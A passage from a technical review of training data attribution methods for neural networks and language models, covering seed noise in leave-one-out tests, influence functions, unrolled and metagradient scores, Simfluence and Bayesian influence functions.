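Some pairs did have a clear and consistent effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on attribution only for those. Finding them need not require leave-one-out retraining for every example, because for influence functions and Grad-Dot, the pairs whose scores varied most between models tended to be those whose leave-one-out effects varied most. Grad-Cos did not show this pattern. Its average p-value on the digits was 0.003 when the initial values varied, against 0.331 for the true effects, so its scores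 made the effects look far more certain than they were. For all three methods, the mean scores did not correlate with the mean leave-one-out effects.

### How many runs an effect needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the target across seeds, and let a be the average change from removing one example. Train R models with the example and R without it, all with different seeds. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of

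σ · √(2/R)

For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, a must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for R gives

R ≈ 15.7 · (σ/a)²

Suppose the test loss has a standard deviation of 0.10 across seeds, and removing an example raises the loss by 0.01 on average. Detecting this increase takes about 1,570 models trained with the example and another 1,570 trained without it. With only one model of each kind, the model trained without the example would have the lower loss 47% of the time.

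The number of models to train grows with the square of the precision. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the same rule in general form, stating that halving the error in one leave-one-out effect takes about four times as many models, and that measuring the effect of every example multiplies the number of models by the size of the training set.

Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. If each model trained with the example shares its seed with a model trained without it, and their results have correlation r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.9 would cut 1,570 to 157. The benefit depends on how long the two runs stay close together, and Schioppa and colleagues saw such runs drift apart exponentially.

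Measurements from real models suggest that a typical example's effect is far below the noise. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained three kinds of model on hundreds of random halves of the data, with 20 or 40 seeds for each half. They compared the variance between seeds with the variance due to the choice of half. The median ratio was 3.43 for an image network on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text.

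These ratios give a rough estimate for single examples. If the output is nearly additive, an example with effect a adds a²/4 to the variance between random halves, and n such examples add na²/4. So (σ/a)² is about n/4 times the measured ratio.

| Model | Training examples | Noise ratio | σ/a for a typical example | Models needed with the example, and again without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3.43 | 207 | 670,000 |
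| BERT, question answering | 50,000 | 0.19 | 49 | 37,000 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 4,656 | 0.39 | 21 | 7,100 |

The GPT-2 figure already includes some benefit from pairing, because Vary and colleagues used the same seeds for every half. Measuring an example with ten times the typical effect takes a hundredth as many models. Training on random halves, as for a datamodel, also takes far fewer runs because each run provides evidence about every example, but it measures the average effect in half-size training sets.

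Noise also makes attribution methods look worse than they are. Vary and colleagues show that if a method's predictions have a correlation of c with the true average outputs, then with R runs per subset the measured correlation will be about

c / √(1 + noise ratio/R)

Noise between training runs lowers any score that compares predictions with retrained models, including LDS. On CIFAR-10, even a perfect method would score only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. One solution is to estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, which leaves more of the budget for additional subsets.

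### Comparing whole distributions of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that earlier leave-one-out tests failed because they used too few runs, and that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, removed single examples, and used unrolling to predict the results. For individual runs, the correlation between predictions and outcomes was near zero. The correlation between the average prediction and the average outcome approached 0.9 as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds, even though the models with and without an example did not share seeds.

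*LoRIF* (2026) applies the same idea to a language model, GPT-2 small, using 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text and 50 seeds. For each seed, it trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each left out a different passage, for a total of 2,550 runs. Averaged over seeds, the scores from two influence-function methods had rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the measured effects. Correlating the measured effects from one half of the seeds with those from the other half would show how much of the gap between these correlations and 1 is due to noise.

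These results support the idea that a training example has an expected influence, averaged over training runs, but not a fixed one. When the seed, data order and software are held constant, training is repeatable, and the leave-one-out effect is exact for that run. It is noise only to someone who wants to know about other runs. But when the correlation between runs is near zero, a score from one model is a poor guide to the same example's effect in the next.

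Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose measuring how training examples affect the distribution of trained models instead of a single model. Removing an example can shift the average prediction, change how much predictions vary between runs, or both. In a small curve-fitting task, the point whose removal changed the distribution most was not the one whose removal moved the average most. Removing it barely moved the average but made the predictions much less certain.

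The choice of measure can almost completely change which subsets rank highest. When random subsets of the concrete data were ranked by the effect of training on them, the top tenth by change in average and the top tenth by change in variance shared only 8% of their members, about what chance would give. For a network trained on MNIST, the overlap was 11%.

Panda and colleagues give an example of two harmful training examples whose removal raises accuracy by the same average amount, 0.1 percentage points. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1 points in every run, while removing the second raises it by 1 point but only in one run out of ten. Someone who will retrain once should probably remove the first. Someone who will train ten models and keep the best has a 65% chance of getting the 1-point gain by removing the second.

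One paper defines influence by how easily a statistical test could tell models trained with an example from models trained without it. The paper argues that when training consists of many small steps, a single number, the distance between two bell curves of equal width, is enough to describe this influence. Measuring that distance directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so the method estimates it from the steps of one run. This requires using variation between steps as a substitute for variation between models with different initial values.

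### The response of the given model

Even with unlimited runs, influence functions might not predict retraining, because they approximate something else. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- **Starting point.** Retraining begins from the original initial values, whereas an influence function describes a change from the trained parameters. A network has many minima, so the two can end in different places.
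- **Damping.** It holds the estimate close to the current parameters.
- **Unfinished training.** If the model has not converged, more training would change it even with all the data in place.
- **Linearisation.** The formula follows a straight line where the true response curves.
- **Solver error.** For large models, software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

Each part of the gap between the influence estimate and the result of retraining was measured by how much it changed the network's outputs on the training data. Across image classifiers, regression networks, an image-compressing network and a small language model, most of the gap came from the starting point, damping and unfinished training. For most networks, linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller. In the language model, unfinished training contributed most.

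Bae and colleagues then define the quantity that influence functions do approximate, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. Let θₛ be the parameters of the given model, whether or not it has converged. The response to removing example i is the θ that minimises

(average change in the outputs on the training data) − (1/n) · ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the given model, using a distance that suits the loss function. For common losses, minimizing this term is equivalent to training on the given model's predictions instead of the true labels. The second term raises the loss on example i to undo its effect. The third term is the damping.

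Without the second term, the minimum is exactly θₛ, so an unconverged model stays where it is unless something pushes it. With it, and with the curvature approximated by the Gauss–Newton matrix G, a step Δ away from θₛ must satisfy

(G + λI)Δ = (1/n) · ∇ℓᵢ(θₛ), so Δ = (1/n) · (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θₛ)

This is the damped influence function. The derivation doesn't require a convex training loss, a converged model or a unique minimum.

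Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with measured changes in test loss for five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from the original initial values, and from −0.28 to 0.51 for continuing from the trained model. For the proximal response, they ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, but the rank correlation in one network was only 0.52.

The poor match with retraining has two possible explanations, and this experiment can't distinguish between them. Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples, so noise could account for much of the mismatch, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues would expect. The close match with the proximal response is easier to explain, because Bae and colleagues defined that quantity so that influence functions are its first-order approximation. The match shows that the approximation is accurate, but not that the proximal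 response is the quantity a user needs. Bae and colleagues argue that the proximal response is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, which don't depend on predicting a retrained model exactly.

### Further training as a reference

In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) suggest a less specialised reference. They consider someone who has downloaded the final model θ_f and has its training data, but not the original training program or any earlier checkpoints. This person can't repeat the original run, but can continue training from θ_f.

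The procedure is to continue training once on all the data and once without example i, and then compare the results. Write θ_f + Δ(all, ξ) and θ_f + Δ(without i, ξ) for the two sets of parameters, where ξ stands for the data order and other random choices. The reference score is

the average over ξ of [L(θ_f + Δ(without i, ξ)) − L(θ_f + Δ(all, ξ))]

Subtracting the run on all the data removes the change that would have happened anyway because the model had not converged. Averaging over ξ keeps the result from depending on one data order.

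Wei and colleagues tested eight methods against this reference on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of film-review sentences. They averaged across 100 seeds for each of 50 or 100 training examples. To keep the result from depending on which batch an example fell in, they subtracted a small share of its loss from every batch instead of dropping it from the batches that contained it.

After a little further training, Grad-Dot was among the closest matches, but its accuracy fell as training continued. Influence functions with a careful solver kept their accuracy for longer, but they never matched the reference as well as Grad-Dot did at its best. Every method did considerably worse on the images and sentences than on tables. Adding seeds brought the reference closer to the scores in every case, and most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20 seeds.

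The reference also has a weakness, because its result depends on how long training continues, and Wei and colleagues do not settle how long that should be. Anyone who reports such a score should therefore also report the number of further training steps.

### Explaining this model or predicting a retrained one

Before choosing a method, a user has to decide which model the question is about. Someone investigating why a deployed model gave a wrong answer needs an explanation for that model's parameters. A different ranking for a model trained with another seed doesn't make the explanation wrong, since that model may have reached its answer from different examples. To check the scores, the user can continue training the deployed model without the top-ranked examples, over 10 or 20 data orders, and see whether the answer changes more than it does after removing random examples.

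Scores from an old model can be used to choose which examples to consider deleting before training a new one, but they aren't evidence of how the deletion will affect the new model. That evidence has to come from training models with and without those examples, using enough seeds to detect an effect large enough to matter. Both the average effect and its spread are needed, because a deletion that helps on average may still make the one model that is deployed worse. If a single example's effect is too small to measure, removing a whole group may produce a measurable effect, but dividing that effect among the group's members requires assuming that their individual effects are additive.

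Neither approach shows how the deployed model acquired its knowledge. Wei and colleagues distinguish a model's sensitivity to an example from the example's contribution during training. A passage may have taught a model a fact early on, and later copies may have reinforced that fact so well that removing the first passage now changes nothing. Measuring the first passage's contribution requires a record of the training run.

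## Accounting for the order in which examples were seen

A record of the training run is especially useful for models that train on each example only once, as large language models often do because their datasets are so big. A model may train on a passage early, while it still predicts text badly, and on an identical passage near the end, when it has little left to learn from it.

An influence function gives these two passages the same score, because identical copies have identical gradients at the final parameters. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes scores that depend on when the model saw each example.

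### Removing an example from one step

Wang and colleagues build on a quantity that Hara, Nitanda and Maehara introduced in 2019. Take a run with fixed initial values and a fixed data order. At step s, leave example i out of the batch, then continue with the same later batches as before. The effect of this single-step removal is

(final test loss with i left out at step s) − (final test loss in the original run)

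If the run uses the example in several epochs, each use has its own effect.

Measuring these effects directly would mean repeating the rest of the run for every example. Unrolling estimates them by following a small change through the later steps. Multiply example i's gradient at step s by 1 − ε, so that ε = 0 is the original run and ε = 1 removes the example. Let r(t) be the derivative of the parameters θ(t) with respect to ε, at ε = 0. If each step adds up the gradients in its batch, the example moved the parameters by −η(s) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ(s)), and weakening it gives

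r(s+1) = η(s) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ(s))

Each later step subtracts η(t) times the gradient of the loss on its own batch. That gradient changes when the parameters change, at a rate given by the batch's Hessian H(t). Differentiating the step therefore gives

r(t+1) = r(t) − η(t) · H(t) · r(t) = (I − η(t)H(t)) · r(t)

where I is the identity matrix. Applying this at every later step, and treating the test loss L as linear in the parameters, gives the unrolled score:

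score of i at step s = η(s) · ∇L(θ(T))ᵀ · (I − η(T−1)H(T−1)) · … · (I − η(s+1)H(s+1)) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ(s))

The derivation does not require a convex loss, a converged model or an invertible Hessian, but it still treats completely removing an example as if it were a small change. TracIn leaves out the product over later steps.

### How later examples overwrite earlier ones

A model with one parameter, w, shows what the product does. Suppose w starts at 0 and the loss on each example is (w − a)², where a is the example's label. This loss has curvature 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step replaces w with 0.8w + 0.2a, so an example labelled 10 moves w from 0 to 2.

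Each later example multiplies what remains of that move by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, whatever its label. After ten of them, 0.8¹⁰ of the move is left, or about 11%. If the ten later examples trained a different parameter, their curvature in the direction of w would be zero, each factor would be 1, and the whole move would remain.

If the model is now trained on an example labelled 10, then on ten examples labelled 0, and finally on a second copy of the first example, w ends at 2.17. It would end at 2.00 without the first copy and at 0.21 without the second, so the second copy has more than eleven times the effect of the first. But the two copies moved w by almost the same amount when they were seen, 2 and 1.96, and their gradients at the final state are identical, so neither the direct moves nor a final-state score would reveal the difference.

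Being early does not in itself make an example less influential. If the model trains on the same example eleven times in a row, skipping any one step leaves ten identical steps, so every step has the same effect of 0.21 on the final w. The first step moves w much further than the last, but the later steps cancel the difference. The eleven effects add up to 2.4, but removing all eleven steps changes w by 9.1. Unrolled scores account for the model state, but their sum still misstates the combined effect of redundant examples.

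The factors can also exceed 1. Where the curvature is −2, each step multiplies the change by 1.2, so after ten steps it is about six times as large. Such growth can produce the exponential separation that Schioppa and colleagues measured between retrained models.

### Computing the scores backwards

To avoid storing a Hessian for every step, Wang and colleagues approximate each one by a sum over the batch, in which each example contributes the product of its gradient with itself. Write gᵢ(s) for the gradient of example i at step s. Their data value embedding, vᵢ(s), is everything in the unrolled score except the test gradient, and under this approximation

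vᵢ(s) = η(s) · gᵢ(s) − η(s) · the sum, over every example j used at a later step t, of [gⱼ(t) · gᵢ(s)] · vⱼ(t)

The calculation starts with examples in the last step, which need no subtraction, and works backwards. The score for any test example is the dot product of vᵢ(s) with that test example's gradient at the final model.

The dot product in square brackets is large when two examples push the parameters in similar directions. An early passage about quantum computing therefore loses much of its value if many similar passages follow it. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses something it had learned. The early passage can lose value even if the model retains the material, because the model would have learned it from the later passages anyway.

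For efficiency, the method saves compressed gradients during training and treats each layer separately. It processed 668 examples per second on one graphics processor, compared with 42 for a fast implementation of influence functions, which has to recompute every gradient at the final model. On a small MNIST network trained with plain gradient descent, its scores correlated strongly in rank with the measured effects of removing examples, while scores from influence functions correlated very weakly.

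They then applied the method to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile, a text collection. They averaged the influence of each batch on the final model's validation loss and divided by the learning rate, so that larger steps would not automatically look more important. Influence was very high briefly at the start, dropped and stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end.

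According to Wang and colleagues, the first batches matter because the loss is falling fast and the gradients are large. Gradients soon shrink, so later steps erase less of what those batches did. Batches from the long middle stretch make smaller changes, and many similar examples follow them. The last batches have the fewest batches after them.

An experiment on choosing training data supports this account of timing. Wang and colleagues filled batches with examples whose gradients resembled those of validation text. Selecting examples this way only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout training. Selecting them only in the opening phase, less than 4% of training, gave about half the improvement. The selection rule did not use the embeddings, so the result provides little evidence about the accuracy of individual scores.

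When a model sees an example can matter more than whether the example exactly matches the test text. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three epochs on Wikipedia articles and used a training passage about a military video game as the test text. After the second and third epochs, that passage was the most influential example, as expected. After the first, a passage about the history of war scored higher because the model had seen the matching passage during the low-influence stretch of training.

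### Matching the optimiser

The unrolled formula above assumes plain gradient descent, which Wang and colleagues used as a stand-in for Adam, a more complicated optimiser. In their 2026 analysis of errors in these methods, Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW, the variant of Adam used to train most modern models. Their formula tracks how removing an example changes both the parameters and the optimiser's internal state (its momentum and scaling).

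They compared the two formulas with measured single-step removals. The table gives rank correlations for some of the models they trained with AdamW.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
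| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Accounting for the right optimiser improved the scores in every case, but a high learning rate still made them unreliable. Each step adds some error because the method treats a curved response as straight. This error is larger at higher learning rates and accumulates over the remaining training steps. When a batch was used near the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked its examples almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on MNIST.

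Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error in each example's score without retraining. On small MNIST networks, these estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true size of the error. A user could therefore identify which scores to distrust without first measuring the effect of removing any examples.

### SOURCE averages over stretches of training

Unrolling normally needs information from every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, avoid this with a method called SOURCE, which needs only a handful of checkpoints. It divides the run into segments and treats the average gradient and average Hessian as constant within each one. Suppose a segment has K steps with learning rate η. In a direction with curvature σ, the share of an earlier change that survives the segment is approximately

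exp(−ηKσ)

For the one-parameter model, the approximation gives exp(−2), or 13.5%, after ten steps, close to the exact 11%. Training therefore erases earlier changes in sharply curved directions and preserves them in flat ones.

SOURCE also needs to know how far an example's gradient moves the parameters within its own segment. In the same direction, the gradient is multiplied by

(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

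where an influence function would use 1/σ. In a nearly flat direction these are very different. If ηK is 1 and σ is 0.01, the influence function multiplies the gradient by 100, as if training had continued until it reached the distant minimum. SOURCE multiplies it by 0.995, because a short run could not have gone that far.

A damped influence function with λ = 1/(ηK) gives almost the same answer, 0.99. Bae and colleagues therefore regard influence functions as roughly equivalent to SOURCE with a single segment. Their result also means that stronger damping (a larger λ) corresponds to a shorter training run.

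SOURCE makes these savings by giving up some detail about order. It estimates the average effect of removing an example from a segment, so it gives the same score to identical copies at the beginning and end of that segment. It distinguishes copies in different segments, which suits models trained first on one dataset and then on another. It requires about as much computation as running an influence function once per checkpoint.

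Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on regression, image and text tasks, using LDS with subsets containing half the training data and at least five training runs per subset. SOURCE did better than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on every task when scores came from a single model. Its advantage was greatest for models that had not converged and for those trained in two stages. With each method's scores averaged over ten models, SOURCE still scored highest on every task except CIFAR-10.

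### Exact derivatives through a whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) removes the approximations to the Hessian. It treats the entire training run, including the optimiser's internal state, as one calculation and differentiates the final target with respect to the weight of each example. Saving every state would take too much memory, so the method saves a few and recomputes the others as it works backwards.

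A single such derivative, called a metagradient, covers every training example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that it therefore predicts the effect of removing any subset. But each new target needs a new metagradient, which in practice takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial values and the data order, so they ask how one specific model would have turned out with different data. When they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, their method, MAGIC, had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the other methods did no better than guessing.

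These results are strong evidence that a single example can have a predictable effect in one run, even in a deep network, but they do not show that the effects of several examples add up. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a group by summing fixed scores, and its accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom increased the share of data removed towards 20%. An exact derivative describes the response to a change much smaller than removing a fifth of the data.

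MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the examples' weights, and many standard training procedures do not respond this way. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point. MAGIC then gives no scores for the data in those steps, although in Pythia-410M the earliest batches were among the most influential.

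Long runs from scratch have proved much harder. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. In a run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% for each step it was carried back through training. At 0.5%, it grows by a factor of about 10⁶⁶ over the whole run, but 32-bit arithmetic can't represent numbers much above 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the derivative kept the numbers finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. With only twelve subsets per seed, neither score can be distinguished from chance.

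The scores worked well over short stretches of training. For a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues scored the data in four windows of 100 steps, and the median LDS was at least 0.86 in each. A dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero on the same subsets. In a smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when they extended the window to 400 steps and also changed the batch size. The rankings did not carry over between runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the rank correlation between scores for the same blocks of text was never above 0.09.

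Even accurate scores from a short window can be a poor guide to a whole category of data. Worked examples of arithmetic had an average score near zero because strongly helpful and strongly harmful blocks cancelled out. But when Lee and colleagues left out all the worked examples for eight further epochs, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same number of random blocks. The deletion lasted far longer than a window, and the worked examples had the same format as the test, so both factors may have contributed to the drop.

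An exact derivative is not always worth the extra time. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on 512 short passages in 16 steps and measured the effects of removing 50 of them. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.845 for the AdamW formula and 0.833 for MAGIC, which took longer. The library by Quirke and colleagues includes the first public implementations of SOURCE and MAGIC, and readers can use it to compare the methods on their own models.

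### Simulating the loss from step to step

Simfluence, the method of Guu and colleagues, does not use gradients at all. It learns from the recorded losses of earlier runs and predicts the loss on a test example after every step of a new one. For a batch of one example, the prediction is

loss after the step = Aᵢ × (loss before the step) + Bᵢ

Each training example i has two numbers, a scale Aᵢ and a shift Bᵢ. For larger batches, Simfluence adds up the scales and the shifts separately. The two examples that take the loss from 100 to 50 to 25 both have a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 0, so swapping them doesn't change the final loss.

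Order changes the final loss when some examples scale the loss and others shift it. Suppose one example halves the loss and another lowers it by 20. Starting from 100, the loss falls to 50 and then 30 if the halving comes first, but to 80 and then 40 if it comes second. An additive model, which sets every scale to 1, predicts the same final loss for both orders.

Guu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on small sets of examples, fitted Simfluence to 20 runs and tested it on 10 others. One task was RTE, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses across test examples. T0 and T5 are language models, and "few parameters" means training changed only a small part of the model.

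| Task and model | Shifts only (additive) | Scales only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, T0, few parameters | 0.543 | 0.599 | 0.887 |
| COPA, T0, few parameters | 0.786 | 0.763 | 0.886 |
| RTE, T0, all parameters | 0.451 | 0.609 | 0.813 |
| COPA, T0, all parameters | 0.278 | 0.629 | 0.628 |
| COPA, T5, all parameters | 0.368 | 0.672 | 0.565 |
| RTE, T5, all parameters | 0.122 | 0.086 | 0.399 |
| Winogrande, T5, all parameters | 0.256 | 0.339 | 0.383 |

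The full version beat the additive one every time. On COPA, a test of choosing the more plausible of two continuations, the version with only scales matched the full version for T0 and beat it for T5 when training changed all the parameters. The full version was much less accurate for T5 than for T0, and Guu and colleagues could not explain why.

As with the pooled correlations for datamodels, a simulator can do well here just by learning which test examples are hard in every run. Comparing versions is still informative because this is equally possible for each of them.

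Simfluence also makes a fixed-influence assumption. An example's effect can vary, but its scale and shift are fixed, and the formula uses no feature of the model state except the test loss. If two models have the same test loss for different reasons, Simfluence predicts that an example will affect them identically. It also treats all examples whose scales reduce the loss as redundant with one another, whether or not they teach the same thing. In Wang and colleagues' recursion, by contrast, redundancy depends on how similar the examples' gradients are.

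The method's fixed scale and shift also can't represent how facts complement each other. Guu and colleagues give the example of learning that Paris is in France and that France is in Europe, which together may teach a model that Paris is in Europe. The method also can't simulate an example that was missing from the earlier runs.

### Sharing a batch

Two examples can interact even when the model sees them at the same moment. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) shows this by measuring influence on an unusual target, the squared distance between the current parameters and the parameters at the end of the run. An example has positive influence if it reduces this distance.

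Let uᵢ be the update from example i and d the vector from the current parameters to the final ones. With plain gradient descent, the influence of example i is

2 · uᵢ · d − ‖uᵢ‖² − the sum of uᵢ · uⱼ over the other examples j in the batch

The last part depends on which examples share the batch. Suppose the final parameters are 1 unit away and an example moves the model 0.5 units towards them. Alone, it reduces the squared distance from 1 to 0.25, so its influence is 0.75. If an identical copy is in the same batch, the two together move the model to the final parameters, reducing the squared distance by 1, so each copy has an influence of 0.5. If the other example had instead moved the model at right angles to the first, the first example's influence would have stayed at 0.75.

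Computing this exactly requires the model state at every step. Nishida and colleagues instead used saved checkpoints of Pythia models and replaced the update from the actual batch with the total change in the model's parameters between two checkpoints, so their reported influences don't depend on which examples shared a batch. In a small model, the rank correlation between the approximate and exact values was 0.59 early in training and 0.95 late in training. With Adam, an example's influence also depends on earlier batches, because the optimiser's state carries information from them.

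### When an example changes the data that comes later

So far, we have assumed that removing an example leaves the rest of the training data unchanged, which is not always realistic. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions, and some language models train on answers they generated themselves. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, points out that an example then has two effects. It updates the model, and it changes the data the updated model goes on to collect.

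Removing an example can mean two things. Replay skips the example's update but keeps the later data from the original run. Intervention also skips the update, but the altered model then collects new data. The two give the same result if the later data do not depend on the model, as with a fixed collection of text.

They can disagree even about whether an example helped. Suppose a learner must find out which of two options, A and B, is better. Its preference for A starts at 0. In the first round it tries A, and its preference rises by 1, which cuts its chance of trying B in the second round from 50% to 20%. Trying B would reveal that B is bad and raise the preference for A by 5, while trying A again would change nothing.

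Under replay, skipping the first update lowers the final preference for A by 1, whichever option the learner tried in the second round. Under intervention, the expected final preference is 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 with the update and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 without it. Skipping the update raises the expected preference for A by 0.5 because the learner is more likely to try B, and B's bad result strengthens the preference for A.

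Rege proves that replay can't recover the effect of intervention in general, even with replays of every possible future and the original probability of each. In the example, those replays would not show the 50% chance that the altered learner tries B. But the effect can be calculated from the original data if the model influences later data only through the actions it chooses, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the original model had some chance of taking every action the altered model might take.

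TracIn, SOURCE and MAGIC all keep the later data fixed, so when a model trains on data it helped to produce, their scores estimate replay effects at best. Measuring the effect of intervention directly requires going back to the state before the example's update, skipping that update, and letting the model collect new data. This has to be repeated several times because the model's choices will vary between runs.

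## Tracking influence through the stages of learning

An unrolled score gives each use of an example one number, its effect on the final model. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, instead measure how one example's influence on another changes during training. They argue that influence can change sign as well as size, so the same example can help a model at one stage and harm it at another. For example, text about dogs may help a model learn what a dog is but hinder it later, when it has to tell poodles from terriers.

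### Why learning can come in stages

Lee and colleagues take their predictions from Bayesian statistics, in which learning produces a probability for every setting of the parameters instead of a single trained model. This distribution, called the posterior, is proportional to

exp(−[ℓ₁(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)]) · φ(θ)

where φ is the prior, the distribution before any data arrive. Settings with a low training loss get more probability.

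If there is one best setting and the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, the posterior narrows steadily as data accumulate. Linear regression usually learns like this. Neural networks have many equally good settings and nearly flat directions, so the amount of room around a solution matters as well as its loss. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for such models, approximates the negative log probability of a region of parameter space as

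n · L + λ · log n

plus smaller terms and a constant that all regions share. L is the lowest average loss in the region, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. A simple solution has a low λ because many nearby settings do almost as well.

The loss term grows in proportion to n, but the complexity term grows only with log n. With little data, most of the probability can therefore be on a simple solution with a higher loss. With more data, the probability moves to a more complex solution with a lower loss. The regions are called phases, and the move from one to another is a phase transition.

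In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found such a transition in a tiny network that represents six features in two dimensions. One solution arranges five of the features as a pentagon, with a λ of 7 and a loss of 0.069. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with a λ of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The theory predicted that the posterior would move from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples, and samples from the posterior showed the move between 600 and 700.

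Gradient descent, however, follows a single path through the parameters and may never reach the phase with the highest posterior probability. Chen and colleagues did not see ordinary training move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They propose a weaker link, that every jump in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition. Most of the jumps they saw between other shapes fitted this hypothesis, and two were unclear. Lee and colleagues say the main gap in their account is the lack of a theory connecting Bayesian learning to training by gradient descent. The Bayesian argument can therefore be used to make predictions about trained networks, but each prediction needs to be tested separately.

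### Influence as a covariance

The posterior also leads to a definition of influence that needs no Hessian. Give example i a small extra weight ε. Before rescaling, this multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(−ε · ℓᵢ(θ)), which shifts probability towards settings where the loss on i is low. Writing E for an average over the posterior, the average loss on example j then changes at the rate

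dE[ℓⱼ]/dε = −(E[ℓᵢℓⱼ] − E[ℓᵢ] · E[ℓⱼ]) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

This negative covariance is the Bayesian influence function. If settings that give a low loss on i also tend to give a low loss on j, the covariance is positive and extra weight on i lowers the loss on j. The numbers below omit the minus sign to keep the convention that positive scores are helpful, although Lee and colleagues plot the negative covariance.

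Sampling the whole posterior of a large network is impractical. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* introduces a local version, which adds the penalty (γ/2) · ‖θ − θ*‖² to the training loss to keep the samples near a checkpoint θ*. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Start from the checkpoint.
2. Take a small gradient step on a random batch, including the penalty's pull back towards the checkpoint, and add random noise to the parameters.
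3. Record the loss on every example of interest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, usually in several separate chains, and compute the covariance of the recorded losses for each pair of examples.

If the training loss were a perfect bowl with Hessian H and the losses on i and j were straight lines near the checkpoint, the covariance would be

∇ℓⱼᵀ (H + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

which is the damped influence function, with γ as the damping. The sampled covariance also picks up the curvature of the two losses.

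The calculation works at any checkpoint, so a researcher can repeat it throughout a training run and plot the score over time. At checkpoints before the model has seen example i, Lee and colleagues interpret the score as the effect of introducing the example.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the sampler, including its step size, γ and the weight given to the training loss, and there is no settled way to choose these values. On CIFAR-10, the sampled scores predicted retrained models about as well as EK-FAC, a widely used approximation to damped influence functions, but they did worse on a fine-tuned Pythia model with 14 million parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested samplers on networks whose true λ they could calculate. At certain parameter settings, the standard sampler's estimates were too low and more variable. Lee and colleagues used a version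 with adaptive step sizes, which did better than the standard one in their own checks.

### What a transition does to influence

Suppose the posterior covers two phases, with a share q of the probability in the second. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the average loss on example i in the first and second phases, and let C₁ and C₂ be the covariances of the two losses within each phase. Averaging the product of the losses over both phases gives

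E[ℓᵢℓⱼ] = (1 − q)(C₁ + aᵢaⱼ) + q(C₂ + bᵢbⱼ)

Subtracting the product of the overall averages, [(1 − q)aᵢ + qbᵢ] · [(1 − q)aⱼ + qbⱼ], leaves

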